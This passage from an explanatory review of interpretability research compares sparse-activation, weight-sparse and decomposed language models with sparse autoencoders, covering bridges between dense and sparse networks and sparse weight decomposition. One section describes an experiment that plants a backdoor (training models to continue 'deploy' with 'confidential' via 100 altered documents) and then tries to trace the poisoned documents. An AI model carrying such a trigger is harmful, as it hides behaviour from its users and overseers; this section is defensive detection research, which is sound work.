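*Training for Interpretability*, a blog post by hisku, reports results that hisku calls preliminary from a language model with about 30 million parameters, trained on the TinyStories collection. In one version of the model, only the most active 10% of neurons in each layer could be active on an input. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about 20.5, compared with 19.8 without the limit, and its neurons responded to a narrower range of contexts. About 35% of the neurons were never active on the validation text.

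SAEs fitted to this model needed fewer active latents than SAEs fitted to the unconstrained one, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The author suggests that the limit makes activity sparse without fully separating the features.

A simpler possible explanation is that the two results reflect the usual trade-off at a different setting, since using fewer latents tends to raise the error in any SAE. Finding out which model is easier to decompose would require comparing the errors at the same number of active latents. The errors should also be measured relative to the variance of the activations, because limiting the neurons may change how large the remaining activations are.

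In the same study, penalizing correlations between neurons made them about 40% less correlated but more polysemantic. Two neurons can be statistically independent and still each respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Likewise, the nearly perpendicular directions in the parity bottleneck don't by themselves give each feature one meaning.

Mack and colleagues also fitted SAEs to a sparse network, though for a different purpose. They trained small parity models to continue "deploy" with "confidential", then tried to find the documents responsible among 100 altered and 12,800 ordinary ones. A random pick would be right 0.78% of the time. They ranked the documents by how similar the model's internal activity on each was to its activity on a prompt containing "deploy", using either the parity features or the latents of SAEs fitted to the same network.

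This comparison controls for more differences than the others do. Both sets of units describe the same network, so the loss and training text are the same, and each method has 48 active units per token. The two methods performed about equally well, though the parity features did better in some later layers, especially layer 10. Precision was low for both, although altered documents turned up more often for prompts with the trigger word than for ordinary prompts. The SAEs were trained on only about 82 million tokens, far fewer than the SAEs discussed earlier. For this task, an SAE seems to add little to a network that already has sparse features, but a better-trained SAE might add more.

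### Bridges between a dense and a sparse network

Bridges combine the two methods in the other direction, by using a sparse network to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside a finished dense model. A bridge connects the two residual streams before every attention and MLP component. Its encoder turns the dense model's activation vector into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

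Each bridge has an encoder, which applies a linear map and keeps only the outputs with the largest absolute values, and a linear decoder. It is therefore a sparse autoencoder for the dense model, and its latents are the sparse model's residual activations. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct the vector at one place, but here the sparse model must also be able to compute the latents at one bridge from those at the previous bridge, using its few nonzero weights. A person can then trace why a latent is active through the sparse model's connections instead of the dense model's.

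Training combines the usual next-token loss with three further terms. Let *h* be the dense model's vector at a bridge, *s* the sparse model's, *f* the encoder and *g* the decoder. The first term is the translation error in both directions, relative to the size of the vector being predicted:

error(f(h), s) + error(g(s), h)

A small error can still matter a great deal to later layers, as the experiments with SAE reconstructions showed. The other two terms therefore test the translations by running them. For the second, the dense model runs up to a bridge, the encoder translates its vector, and the sparse model does the rest. The third starts with the sparse model and lets the dense model finish. Both compare the resulting next-token probabilities *q* with the dense model's own probabilities *p*, using the KL divergence:

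Σ p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the dense model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.037.

A four-layer model has eight components, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to take each component from one model or the other. Ideally, all of them would work, but to save computation, Gao and colleagues train only on those that switch models once.

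To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the channel's value is 2 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one, so switching from double to single changes it by −3. If the decoder maps this channel to the direction (0.1, 0, −0.2), they add (−0.3, 0, 0.6) to the dense model's vector, or a fraction of this for a weaker intervention.

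In the first test, a channel in the sparse model distinguished single from double quotation marks. The prompt opened a string with a double mark, and the researchers moved the channel towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

The second test used a channel that was strongly negative on lines starting with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon in Python. The dense model should start a new line after "return True", but moving the channel towards its value for "while True" made the model more likely to produce a colon instead. The effect was weaker than in the first test.

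These tests show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that affects the dense model in the expected way. But there are only two tests, and Gao and colleagues picked the channels by hand from circuits for the same tasks. The bridges also learned to produce vectors from which the dense model makes the right predictions, so an effect on the output is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it would otherwise be. The evidence would be stronger if changing an early channel altered the dense model's later activations as expected from the sparse model.

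Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary. Using weight-sparse models to explain everything a leading model does would take too much compute, so they suggest training a bridged model only on text that involves one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

### Sparse weights and sparse activations together

The weight-sparse models also limit activations, so they combine two kinds of sparse training. Gao and colleagues found that each affects the other. Sparser weights make the activations in the residual stream more concentrated. Because these activations are rarely exactly zero, the researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are large. A vector with equal numbers of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1. If 99% of the entries are zero and the rest are split equally between 1 and −1, the kurtosis is 100.

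Sparse weights also let a model have more active units before those units become polysemantic. This may be because limiting connections already makes the model less likely to spread a feature over many units, so the limit on activations can be looser. A parity model, with its dense weights, may need a stricter limit for the same effect. Gao and colleagues expect routing between experts to help similarly, by letting a model have more nonzero weights without mixing its computations, and they propose combining it with weight sparsity.

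Even with both constraints, some concepts are spread over a few nodes that also do other things. A little superposition may be useful to the network however it is trained. Or the sparse models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer while the largest SAEs have millions. Widening the sparse models could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Splitting the weights of a finished model

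Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, bring sparse weights to a dense model without training a separate network. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. If the column is (1, 0, 1) and the row is (2, 0, 0), the unit adds the first and third inputs and sends twice the total to the first output. The method looks for the A and B with a fixed number of nonzero entries that best reproduce the original matrix's outputs on sample activations. A variant uses only the weights.

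Yan and colleagues compared these units with transcoders and with another method that splits weights into learned components. They made the comparison on single MLP matrices in GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The model's loss was nearly the same with each replacement. On the tasks tested, circuits made of the new units generally needed fewer connections to preserve the behaviour, and removing the selected units disrupted it. The decomposition also used less than 1% as much data.

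Counting connections favours this method, as it did weight-sparse models earlier, because a transcoder latent can connect to every input and output coordinate and so adds thousands of connections to a circuit. Counting units is a fairer comparison, and Yan and colleagues report that their circuits usually had fewer units as well.

The units are also less sparse than the name suggests. One MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small has about 2.4 million entries, and the main comparison uses half that many nonzero weights. In another experiment, twelve such matrices yielded 9,208 units, or about 767 per matrix. If the matrix in the main comparison were split into that many units, each would have around 1,500 connections. Nothing limits how many units are active on an input, and there are about as many units as output dimensions. If the matrix handles more features than that, some units must take part in several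 features.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, which left about 32% as many nonzero weights and gave a loss of 3.90. Training those weights further lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch. The decomposition and further training took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch.

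That ratio excludes GPT-2's original training text, so it shows how much less text is needed when starting from an existing model. The weight-sparse model is also a mild version of the design, with about 68% of its weights at zero and no limit on activations. Circuits from the two models performed similarly on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuit barely hurt the weight-sparse model or improved its score, while the decomposed GPT-2 depended on its circuit.

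The further training optimises next-token prediction, so the resulting model may no longer compute exactly as GPT-2 did. Some of the units are still interpretable. In a circuit for the task about years, four of the six units the researchers inspected seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. But units in the first matrix of an MLP often affect one another through the nonlinear function that follows, and Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.
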